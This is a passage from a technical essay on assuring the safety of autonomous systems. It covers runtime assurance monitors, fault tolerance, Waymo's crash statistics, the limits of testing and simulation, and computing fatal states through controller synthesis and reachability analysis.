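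Sifakis and his collaborators have applied this idea to software that mixes critical and best-effort services, including multimedia software. In a simplified example, a video encoder has 40 ms to process each frame in ten steps. A step takes at most 3 ms at low quality and at most 6 ms at high quality, although high quality usually takes only 2.5 ms. Guaranteeing high quality in the worst case would require a processor 1.5 times as fast.

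Instead, the controller allows high quality for the next step only if the frame would still be on time with that step taking 6 ms and every later step taking 3 ms. When the steps take their usual 2.5 ms, all ten run at high quality and the frame is ready after 25 ms. If they take the full 6 ms, the controller switches to low quality after three steps and finishes within 39 ms. The designers can prove in advance that no frame is ever late, using the invariant

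elapsed time + 3 ms × remaining steps ≤ 40 ms.

The encoder's designers don't have to predict which frames will be difficult. But the encoder is an easy case, because it can always switch to low-quality encoding, which has a known worst-case time. A car's equivalent fallback is braking, and how well that works depends on the road.

Sifakis acknowledges that an adaptive controller can take so long to choose an objective and plan how to achieve it that recovery comes too late, and says that a crude, fast response is often better than a refined, slow one. An adaptive controller is also harder to verify than a fixed response to one hazard, because it handles many hazards and changes as it learns.

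Sifakis and Harel describe runtime assurance, a simpler way to handle hazards that are hard to predict. A trusted monitor checks an untrusted system for violations of a few essential properties, and a trusted backup takes over when it finds one. The monitor does not look for the cause of the violation. If the gap to an obstacle is getting too short, the car should brake whether the reason is a ladder that fell off a lorry, a bug in the planner or an attacker who has taken control of it.

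Guaranteeing only that fatal states are avoided is a good way to handle the problem of listing hazards, since many causes lead to the same few dangerous states. It fails when the cause also disables the response, as when ice makes braking ineffective, or when the monitor's measurements don't reveal the danger. Engineers still have to look for these kinds of hazards, but the list should be much shorter.

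### Sifakis's position since 2023

Sifakis still argues against requiring full proof, but his recent papers do not claim that anyone has shown runtime assurance to work. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to telecommunication networks and describes the ideas behind runtime assurance as still emerging. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) rejects full proof more strongly, saying that systems of many interacting agents, whose membership and organisation keep changing, are too complex to validate formally.

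The 2026 paper describes safety in terms of *invariant goals*, which an agent must respect continuously, such as never colliding. The agent also has *transient goals*, such as reaching a destination, and its plans must respect the invariant goals while keeping the transient ones achievable. Recovery now includes maintaining the agent's own operating conditions, such as working brakes and sufficient battery charge. The agent monitors these conditions and sets itself a new goal when one fails. For example, a car whose battery falls below 15% chooses between two charging stations and returning to base. This extension is useful because a car that acts at 15% may avoid a flat battery on a motorway.

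But Sifakis presents this architecture as a theoretical model. He says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components cannot currently achieve, and that robustly guaranteeing their behaviour is still an unsolved problem. He describes an architecture that makes the agent's knowledge explicit as a possible way to compensate, not a proven solution. He also rejects the argument that AI systems are already "good enough" for some applications. He therefore does not think that accepting some mistakes justifies deploying a system without evidence that it can recover from them.

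### The two standards as claims about every execution

Correctness at design time keeps the system in T, the set of trustworthy states. Avoidance of fatal states also lets it enter N, the set of recoverable states, provided that it returns to T in time. If x(t) is the state at time t and D is the deadline for recovery, the second standard requires that in every execution and at every time t,

x(t) ∈ T ∪ N, and if x(t) ∈ N, then x(t′) ∈ T for some t′ between t and t + D.

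The deadline makes this look like a different kind of claim from the first standard, but the two can be put in the same form. Add a clock c to the system that reads zero in trustworthy states and otherwise shows how long ago the system left them. Avoidance of fatal states then requires that every reachable pair (x, c) satisfies

x ∈ T, or x ∈ N and c ≤ D.

Avoiding fatal states means that every reachable state of the enlarged system belongs to a set of acceptable states, which is the same kind of claim as correctness at design time. Builders who want to guarantee this before deployment still have to prove it, and they can use the same methods, such as finding an inductive invariant.

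Proving only that a system avoids fatal states requires very few assumptions about the primary controller, the component that normally drives. Suppose this is a neural network that nobody understands, in a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². A monitor checks the speed and the gap to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, the worst the network can do before the next check is accelerate fully. The car then travels about 2.0 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs about 25.8 m to stop. If the monitor applies full braking at any gap below 27.8 m, the network cannot take the car from 20 m/s into a fatal state between checks, whatever it computes. The proof has to cover the monitor, the brakes and the limit on acceleration, but none of the network's parameters.

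The monitor also has to track time, because a network that slowed the car gently could keep it in the recoverable states past the deadline without coming close to a collision.

In return, the designers have to prove things about N that they would not have to prove if the system were correct at design time. A system that never leaves T needs no recovery procedure, and its designers don't have to find the boundary between its recoverable and fatal states.

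Proof and monitoring can also support each other. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a single safety argument that combines formal verification at design time with runtime monitoring and is revised as the system evolves. The monitors can check the assumptions behind the proof. If the car's proof assumes braking at 8 m/s², the car can measure its deceleration whenever it brakes and increase its safety margins if the figure drops.

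### Self-stabilization and fault tolerance

Computer scientists studied recovery as a form of correctness long before self-driving cars. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), Edsger Dijkstra considered a ring of machines in which exactly one should hold a privilege at any time, such as permission to use a shared printer. He called a system self-stabilizing if, from any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state in finitely many moves and then stays in legitimate states.

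In a three-machine version of one of his solutions, machines A, B and C each store 0, 1 or 2. The rules are:

- A is privileged when its number equals C's, and it moves by adding one to its number (2 becomes 0).
- B is privileged when its number differs from A's, and it moves by copying A's number.
- C is privileged when its number differs from B's, and it moves by copying B's number.

If the numbers are 0, 1, 0, all three machines are privileged. If B then moves, the numbers become 0, 0, 0 and only A is privileged. With three machines, two moves are always enough to leave a single privilege, whichever machines make them. No machine detects that anything was wrong, so recovery doesn't always require detection.

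In Dijkstra's system, the legitimate states are trustworthy, all others are recoverable and none is fatal. While the system is recovering, however, two machines may use the printer at once. That might spoil a page, but if the machines were sharing a road junction instead, the same mistake could cause a crash. Self-stabilization is therefore enough on its own only when the mistakes a system makes during recovery are tolerable.

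In *Closure and Convergence* (1993), Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda generalized the theory by specifying which faults a system should tolerate. They treat a fault, such as a corrupted number, as another kind of transition. The system's *invariant* is the set of states it occupies in normal operation, and its own transitions never take it out of that set. Its *fault-span* is a larger set that it stays in even when the specified faults occur. This property of staying within a set is called *closure*. *Convergence* means that once faults stop, the system returns to the invariant from any state in the fault-span. Dijkstra's systems are the special case in which the fault-span contains every state.

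If the invariant is T and the fault-span lies within T ∪ N, this comes close to Sifakis's standard. The main difference is that convergence has no deadline and may happen only after the faults stop, whereas a car may have to recover while its sensor is still broken.

The fault-span also depends on which faults the designers specified, so an unforeseen fault may take the system out of it. Designers don't have to list every fault individually, though, because they can specify faults by their effects. For example, specifying that the planner may output any command covers every possible planner bug.

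A later classification, which Felix Gärtner (1999) sets out in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, distinguishes systems by whether safety and liveness survive the faults:

| Type of fault tolerance | What happens when faults occur | In terms of the three groups of states |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Safety and liveness both hold | The system stays in trustworthy states |
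| Fail-safe | Safety holds, but progress may stop | The system avoids harm states but may never return to trustworthy ones |
| Nonmasking | Safety may fail for a while, but normal operation eventually resumes | The system may pass through recoverable states, or even harm states, on its way back |

Avoiding fatal states combines features of three kinds of fault tolerance: masking, as when triple modular redundancy hides the failure of one copy; fail-safe, as when a car stops at the roadside and stays there; and nonmasking, as in Dijkstra's ring. Under this approach, a car must never collide, even when faults occur, but it may break a less serious rule, such as keeping a 50 m gap, as long as it returns to normal by the deadline. A permanent stop at the roadside counts as a successful recovery only if the designers classified that state as trustworthy.

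### Four conditions for the guarantee

Suppose the primary controller takes a car out of the trustworthy states and towards a fatal one. For a monitor and a backup controller to bring it back every time, four conditions have to hold:

1. *The fatal boundary is known.* The monitor has to intervene on the safe side of it. If the designers assume braking at 8 m/s² and a wet road allows only 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop instead of 25 m, and a threshold of 27.8 m is much too short.
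2. *The system detects danger in time.* Even with the right threshold, taking half a second to recognise an obstacle uses up 10 m at this speed.
3. *A recovery exists.* From every state in which the monitor may have to intervene, the backup must be able to reach a trustworthy state by the deadline, whatever the surroundings do, without passing through a fatal state. Stopping is not a recovery for a car on a level crossing with a train approaching.
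4. *The safety mechanism works.* The monitor, the backup and the switch between them have to function when needed, and the primary controller must not be able to disable them. If the planner and the monitor run on the same computer, one crash can stop both.

These conditions are enough for a system that starts in a trustworthy state. Whenever it approaches the fatal boundary, the monitor notices while recovery is still possible and the backup returns it to a trustworthy state, from which the same argument applies again. By induction, no execution enters a fatal state. (To meet the deadline as well, the monitor has to intervene while there is still enough time to recover.)

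Engineers may be able to show only that the conditions are very likely to hold. The method can still help a great deal, because the backup has to work only when the primary controller fails. Sifakis says that best-effort systems may have as many as 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. Suppose the primary controller takes the car towards a fatal state at this rate, once in 10,000 hours, and the backup fails on one in 10,000 of these occasions. The car then enters a fatal state about once in 100 million hours. This is the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that Sifakis called for in 2026, although neither part is nearly that reliable by itself.

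Both parts may fail for the same reason, which weakens the argument. Fog that causes the planner to make an error may also hide the obstacle from the monitor. If the mechanism failed one in ten times it was needed, the car would enter a fatal state once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often.

### What the weaker standard gives up

A system can avoid fatal states without doing its job. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that arrive at a four-way stop and, each obeying the right-of-way rule, wait for one another forever with no risk of collision. Sifakis mentions a real fleet of autonomous vehicles that blocked an intersection for hours even though each vehicle was following its programming correctly. Stopping may also be unsafe for others, for example if an ambulance is stuck behind the cars, and a safety requirement limited to collisions doesn't cover that danger. Designers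 can add a requirement to clear the intersection within a certain time, but then they have to show that the cars can meet it together.

The deadline also limits how long each recovery takes, but not how many there are. A car that has to brake hard every few minutes can meet the standard as long as it recovers each time, even though few people would want to ride in it.

Harm that builds up gradually is more dangerous. A medical pump might occasionally deliver a little too much of a drug that stays in the body. Each time, a monitor detects the error and restores the correct rate within a minute. If one error adds 2% of a harmful dose, 50 errors can injure the patient even though every recovery succeeded. The amount of the drug in the body is part of the state, so reaching the harmful dose counts as entering a fatal state and violates the standard. But a monitor that checks only the current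 rate will not detect this. The designers have to know that the total matters and build the monitor to track it and stop the pump while there is still a margin.

Some requirements allow no recovery once they are violated. If a system discloses a patient's records to a stranger, closing the leak prevents further disclosures but cannot undo the first, so every state after the disclosure is fatal. For a requirement like this, N contains no states in which the violation has already happened, and the system can recover only from warning signs, such as an unauthorized user who has logged in but not yet reached the records.

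## The case for relying on testing and operating experience

Correctness at design time and avoidance of fatal states both depend on proofs about a model. A third approach is to judge a system by how often it hurts people in use. In 2018 Sifakis noted disapprovingly that developers of large-scale systems such as web services preferred purely empirical methods.

The crash rate measured in testing and operation includes crashes from any cause, whether black ice, a misread sensor, a mistake in the specification or a hazard that nobody had thought of, so it covers things that no model contains. Engineers can count collisions without defining "a person directing traffic" in terms of sensor readings. Delaying deployment also does harm, because people go on crashing while engineers work on the proofs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites a RAND Corporation modelling study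 which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

A crash rate counts only harm states, though, and misses doomed states that happen to end well, as when the other driver swerves.

### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human figure taken as exact.

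| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It has no data on human mileage by time of day, so it can't adjust for the greater danger of driving late at night. The comparison group includes all drivers, even drunk and distracted ones.

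Besides chance, the results depend on which crashes are counted. According to a national estimate, about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figure depends on police reports, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it has not obtained the report in time. The count includes only three crashes, so three missing ones would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, so if a stalled Waymo caused two other cars to collide, the crash would not count.

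In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is 68% lower, with a range of about 60% to 76% when only chance variation in the 64 crashes is considered.

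The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. But for injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, which is good evidence that Waymo's result does not depend on its choice of method.

Some of Waymo's apparent safety benefit might come from comparing new cars with old ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars explains very little.

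Operating experience also shows which dangers remain. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that, of eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. In Waymo's latest data, injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48% and make up almost half of the total. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes are therefore probably other drivers running into Waymo's cars, which a proof that a car never hits an obstacle ahead would not have covered.

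These rates can be calculated only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Other US operators have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. This can show that intersection crashes make up an unusually small share, but not whether the overall crash rate is high or low. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues warn that, even with mileage data, reading every crash report by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

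### How much experience a claim needs

Suppose a system causes harm at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that each event is independent of the others. The probability that it causes none in n miles is then

e^(−λn).

To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. Otherwise a system that bad could too easily have had a clean record by luck. Solving for n gives

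n ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Showing that a system meets a target failure rate therefore takes a failure-free distance of about three divided by that rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when the US average was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is at least that safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

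Waymo has driven almost that far, but the formula applies only if nobody died. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet with the typical human death rate would have about three deaths on average in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo from it. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing it is below some limit, takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

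Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by testing requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. Ten thousand aircraft in continuous flight would need 34 years to accumulate them, and after any redesign the count would arguably have to restart. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish reliability at this level. They also rejected estimating reliability by testing several redundant versions separately and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody can test whether such rare failures are independent.

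Whether the empirical view is practical therefore depends on the target. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical tasks is 27 times stricter, and demonstrating it would take 7.5 billion miles of driving. An operator can show that its fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do long before it can show that the fleet meets Sifakis's target.

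### When the software changes

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the software in these cars keeps changing. A new release may contain a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Sifakis points out that Tesla's monthly software updates break the rule against modifying a critical system once it is on sale.

Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and acknowledges that separating them by release would weaken the statistics. Its totals can still be used to estimate what could be learned from a single release. The fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars at their usual rate would have about 11. If a release raised the cars' injury crash rate to the human level, the increase would be clear within weeks, but only after people had been hurt. Human drivers would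 cause about 0.2 deaths over the same distance, so a month without a death is almost no evidence about whether a release is more likely to kill.

There is no sign in the record so far that updates have made the cars worse. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. For the total to stay at 82%, the reduction over the additional 51 million miles must have been roughly 80% to 85%, if the roads and the method stayed much the same.

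Bayesian methods offer a way to use old miles without pretending that nothing has changed. They begin with a probability based on earlier evidence and revise it as new evidence arrives. Suppose that earlier releases, simulation and proofs of some components make engineers 90% confident that a new release will almost never kill anyone. In the remaining 10% of cases, they assume that it kills at the human rate. After n miles without a death, the probability that it is the safer kind is

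0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λn)).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance required without the prior evidence. The reduction depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence, and engineers who were wrong to be that confident could deploy a dangerous release sooner.

For very low failure rates, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If the bad case is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, then 10 million hours without a failure raise the engineers' confidence from 90% to only 90.09%. Bayesian methods can combine a test record with other evidence, but they don't refute Butler and Finelli, because someone still has to supply evidence strong enough to justify the prior.

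Before a release, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using acceptance criteria and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses its crash data only later, to check whether this process works.

### Relating simulated miles to real ones

Simulation can provide evidence about a software release before it reaches the road. Most real miles are uneventful, so testers can learn more from each simulated mile by starting simulations close to danger. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

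Results like these become an estimate of real risk only if someone also knows how often each situation arises:

crashes per mile = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per mile) × (probability of a crash when it does).

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and the software crashes the car in two of 10,000 varied simulations of this. Cut-ins would then contribute two crashes per billion miles. A fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to meet 10,000 of them on the road, so simulation can provide evidence that would otherwise require far more driving. But adding up the crash rates for each scenario leaves out every situation that nobody has listed. Scenario-based testing therefore loses one advantage of operating experience, which can expose the system to situations that nobody anticipated.

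*TeraSim* (2025) simulates traffic whose participants respond to one another, so that dangerous situations can arise without anyone scripting them. It tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. It estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

That number could reflect a very poor planner, simulated traffic that is harsher than real traffic, or both. Finding out would require comparing simulated and real crash rates for the same software. The test also gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects, so it could not reveal crashes that begin with a perception error.

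Sifakis and Harel similarly object to developers treating a low enough risk per simulated mile as nearly a guarantee of safety. Some simulated miles test a car much harder than others, so the total means little unless developers explain how simulated miles relate to real ones and how many of the relevant situations they cover.

### Why Sifakis and Harel still rely on simulation

Sifakis and Harel nevertheless consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system. This is consistent with their support for runtime assurance, because runtime assurance is a way to build a system, and the finished system still has to be validated. Runtime assurance protects a few essential properties of one agent, but a transport system contains many agents that affect one another. Simulation can at least run all of them together, neural networks included.

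Their proposed test environment has three parts:

- The *simulator* runs the vehicles and their surroundings in short steps. At each step it tells every vehicle what is nearby, collects the vehicles' responses and works out the new *configuration*, which includes their positions on a map as well as their internal states.
- The *scenario generator* steers the simulation towards situations worth testing, for example by changing where vehicles start or which routes they take. It has to adapt as the run unfolds, because an order to accelerate makes no sense if the vehicle's own collision-avoidance rules forbid it.
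- The *monitor* checks each run against formal requirements. Unlike the monitor in a runtime assurance system, it only judges the run and cannot override the vehicle. It also sends its results back to the generator, which can use them to choose the next test.

To test a four-way stop, the generator might have four cars arrive at the same moment. The monitor would check that no two cars touch and that each gets through within a minute. The second check would catch a standoff, which a collision count would miss.

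The simulator has to be realistic and give the monitor an exact description of each configuration, and these two aims can conflict. Many industrial simulators run on video-game software, which produces convincing images but doesn't necessarily track facts such as which car has the right of way.

The hardest problem is deciding when to stop testing. Software testers can measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. For a self-driving car, the equivalent would be the share of relevant situations tested, but nobody has a complete list of those. Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping situations that ought to have the same outcome and testing one from each group. For example, three cars following each other along a lane are in much the same situation on any stretch of the road if their speeds and gaps are similar.

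When testers group similar situations, one test could stand for thousands, but only if the situations in each group do not differ in ways that matter. Most traffic rules do not mention weather, so a tester concerned with right of way might group a wet junction with a dry one, even though a car needs longer to stop at the wet one.

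## Whether the fatal region can be computed

A monitor can keep a system out of fatal states only if its designers know which states those are. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, the braking formula identifies them. Most systems have no such formula, but if there are few enough states, a computer can find the fatal ones by working backwards from the states where harm occurs.

### Working backwards from harm

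Sifakis also helped develop this method. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, which he published with Maler and Pnueli in 1995, treats control as a game against the environment. In each state, the controller picks a command, and the environment then picks one of that command's possible outcomes. A command is safe only if all its outcomes are acceptable, because the controller cannot choose which one occurs.

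The fatal states can then be found in three steps:

1. Start with a set that contains only the harm states.
2. Add every state in which each available command has at least one outcome already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Here is a small model of a car following another one:

| State | Command | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Keep speed | Cruise or close |
| Cruise | Slow | Cruise |
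| Close | Keep speed | Close or harm |
| Close | Brake | Cruise or skid |
| Skid | Steer | Shoulder or harm |
| Skid | Brake | Harm |
| Shoulder | Stop | Shoulder |

The first round adds "skid", because both of its commands can end in harm. It doesn't add "close", because braking there leads to "cruise" or "skid", and neither was in the set when the round began. The second round adds "close", because braking there can lead to "skid", which is now in the set. The third round adds nothing. "Cruise" stays out because slowing always leads back to "cruise", and "shoulder" stays out because the car remains there.

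The computation also produces a controller. In each state outside the fatal set, the controller may use any command whose outcomes all lie outside the set. It must never keep its speed in "cruise", because that may lead to "close".

If the car has better tyres and braking never causes a skid, "close" has a safe command. The computation then stops with only "harm" and "skid" in the set, and the car may keep its speed while cruising. An engineer who forgot to include skidding would also find that the car may keep its speed, with no warning that anything was missing.

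Maler and his co-authors run the computation the other way round. They begin with all the states and remove those from which the controller cannot guarantee safety:

W₀ = all states, and Wᵢ₊₁ = F ∩ π(Wᵢ).

F is the set of harmless states, and π(W) contains every state in which some command leads only to states in W. From any state in Wᵢ, the controller can avoid harm for at least i steps. When the set stops shrinking, it is the largest safe set. Maler and colleagues show that no controller of any kind can guarantee safety from a state outside this set, so every such state is fatal. They also show that the controller needs no memory of earlier states.

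The method also extends to systems with clocks, in which the environment can act at any moment rather than only on its turn. In one example, a runner has to cross one of two bridges, and her opponent must block one of them before a time limit. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to reach the junction, 5 more to reach either bridge and 5 to cross it, and the opponent has 18 seconds to choose. Her best plan is to wait at the junction until the 18 seconds are up and then take the open bridge, finishing after 28 seconds. If she has to finish within 25 seconds, her starting position is already fatal because no strategy guarantees a win, although she may still win if her opponent makes a mistake.

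### Events that the controller cannot prevent

Engineers had already solved a closely related problem for factories and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a supervisor that can forbid some events but cannot make any event happen. The events it cannot forbid include machine breakdowns and lost network packets.

They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for either the cat or the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except a cat door between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started. Of the 25 combinations of positions, five are harm states because the animals share a room. The state with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3 is also fatal, because the cat may walk through the door that can't be closed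 and the supervisor can't make the mouse leave.

If the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in, and if the mouse leaves first, it shuts the cat in. This is the least restrictive solution, meaning it permits everything any safe supervisor could permit. Their basic model always has exactly one such solution, because if two sets of behaviour are each enforceable, so is their union. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, had shown how to compute it as a *fixpoint*, a set that another round of the computation leaves unchanged.

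The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the method suffers from the same state explosion as model checking, and engineers reduce it with similar techniques. In *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Timed Systems*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli represent sets of states by formulas instead of listing their members. For 20 switches, the formula "switch 1 or switch 2 is off" describes 786,432 of the 1,048,576 states in a few words. This helps a great deal when the fatal set has a short description, but it may not have one.

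Another technique is to analyse the components separately. Ramadge and Wonham consider machines that must not all enter certain states at once, such as using a shared tool. If the machines are otherwise independent, an algorithm can find the least restrictive supervisor in polynomial time without building the combined model. But if the machines share even one event, there is in general no polynomial-time algorithm. Road vehicles constantly affect one another, so they are unlikely to be independent enough for this technique.

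### Continuous motion

The positions and speeds of cars and aircraft vary continuously, so a computer can't check their states one at a time. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, a common approach is to build a finite model of the physical system and apply the finite methods to it. Suppose the model divides the gap to an obstacle into cells 10 m long. For a car at 20 m/s that needs 25 m to stop, the cell from 20 to 30 m contains both fatal and recoverable states. The model has to treat the whole cell as fatal, which wastes 5 m of usable road. Smaller cells waste less road but give the computer more cells to check.

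Roboticists call a fatal state an "inevitable collision state". Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), defining it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. According to *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, the region these states form is hardly larger than the obstacle itself at low speeds but grows quickly with speed. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s², the region extends 1.6 m in front of a wall when the car is moving at 5 m/s and 100 m when it is moving at 40 m/s.

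Removing collisions and the states that make them inevitable leaves the viability kernel, the largest set of states within which some controller can keep the system safe forever. This holds if the robot knows how the obstacles will move. If it doesn't, more states are fatal. Suppose a pedestrian may stop or keep walking. Swerving left avoids her only if she stops, and swerving right avoids her only if she keeps walking. The robot could avoid a collision in either case, but if it has to choose before it knows what she will do, no action is sure to work.

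A collision that "eventually" occurs may also be far in the future, and nobody can predict traffic indefinitely. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* takes an algorithm for approximating the kernel and adapts it for robots among moving obstacles. According to the paper, ensuring safety forever is not possible in general, but its method does so in two special cases. Some designers settle for a weaker guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

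For simple enough motion, the kernel has an exact boundary. Hobbs and colleagues work it out for a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Its position x₁ is negative until it reaches the obstacle at zero, x₂ is its velocity, and its thrusters can produce any acceleration u between −1 and 1. The highest safe speed is

x₂ = √(−2x₁).

At a distance of 8, for example, the spacecraft can safely travel at a speed of 4 and no faster. This is the braking formula with a deceleration of 1. To see that no cleverer controller could do better, consider the quantity

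h = −2x₁ − x₂²,

which is zero on the boundary and positive on the safe side. While the spacecraft is approaching the obstacle, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Since x₂ is positive and u is at least −1, h can never increase. Full reverse thrust keeps it constant and anything gentler reduces it.

A spacecraft that stops in time has x₂ = 0 and x₁ ≤ 0, so h is at least zero when it stops. If h is negative at the start, the spacecraft can't reach such a state and must collide. If h is zero or more at the start, full reverse thrust keeps h at or above zero until the spacecraft has stopped.

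### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Few systems are simple enough for someone to find a quantity like h by hand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one numerically.

Let l(x) be the clearance in state x, meaning the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle. Let V(x) be the smallest clearance that will occur from x onwards under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the viability kernel, and those with V(x) < 0 are fatal.

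The computation starts with V₀ = l and works backwards in short time steps Δt:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_d Vₖ(x + f(x, u, d)Δt) }.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance d. The formula finds the control that does best against the worst disturbance, then takes the smaller of the resulting clearance and the current one. This is the backward computation for finite systems, except that each state gets a margin instead of a yes or no. As the time step shrinks, the formula becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

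For the approaching spacecraft, V(x) = −x₁ − x₂²/2, which is the distance left to the obstacle when it stops. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 2, it stops after travelling 2, so V is 6. If a disturbance can push the spacecraft towards the obstacle with an acceleration of up to 0.2, its guaranteed deceleration is only 0.8, and V becomes −x₁ − x₂²/1.6. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 4, which was just safe without the disturbance, V is now −2 and the state is fatal. The highest safe speed at that distance falls to about 3.6.

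The drawback is that the memory and computing time needed grow rapidly with the number of variables. The usual method stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points along each dimension, the spacecraft's two variables need 10,000 points. Six variables, enough for the relative position and velocity of two aircraft, need 10¹². Storing one four-byte number for each point would take 4 terabytes, and a computer that updated a billion points per second would need almost 17 minutes for each time step. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation add up to twelve variables, which need 10²⁴ points, far too many to store or update in practice.

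Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of variables. Hobbs and colleagues describe the wingman and its leader with eight variables, two for each aircraft's position and two for its velocity. If only relative motion matters, four are enough, and the grid shrinks from 10¹⁶ points to 10⁸. But an aircraft's ability to turn depends on its own speed and heading, so a realistic model may need some of the discarded variables.

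### Why no algorithm works for every system

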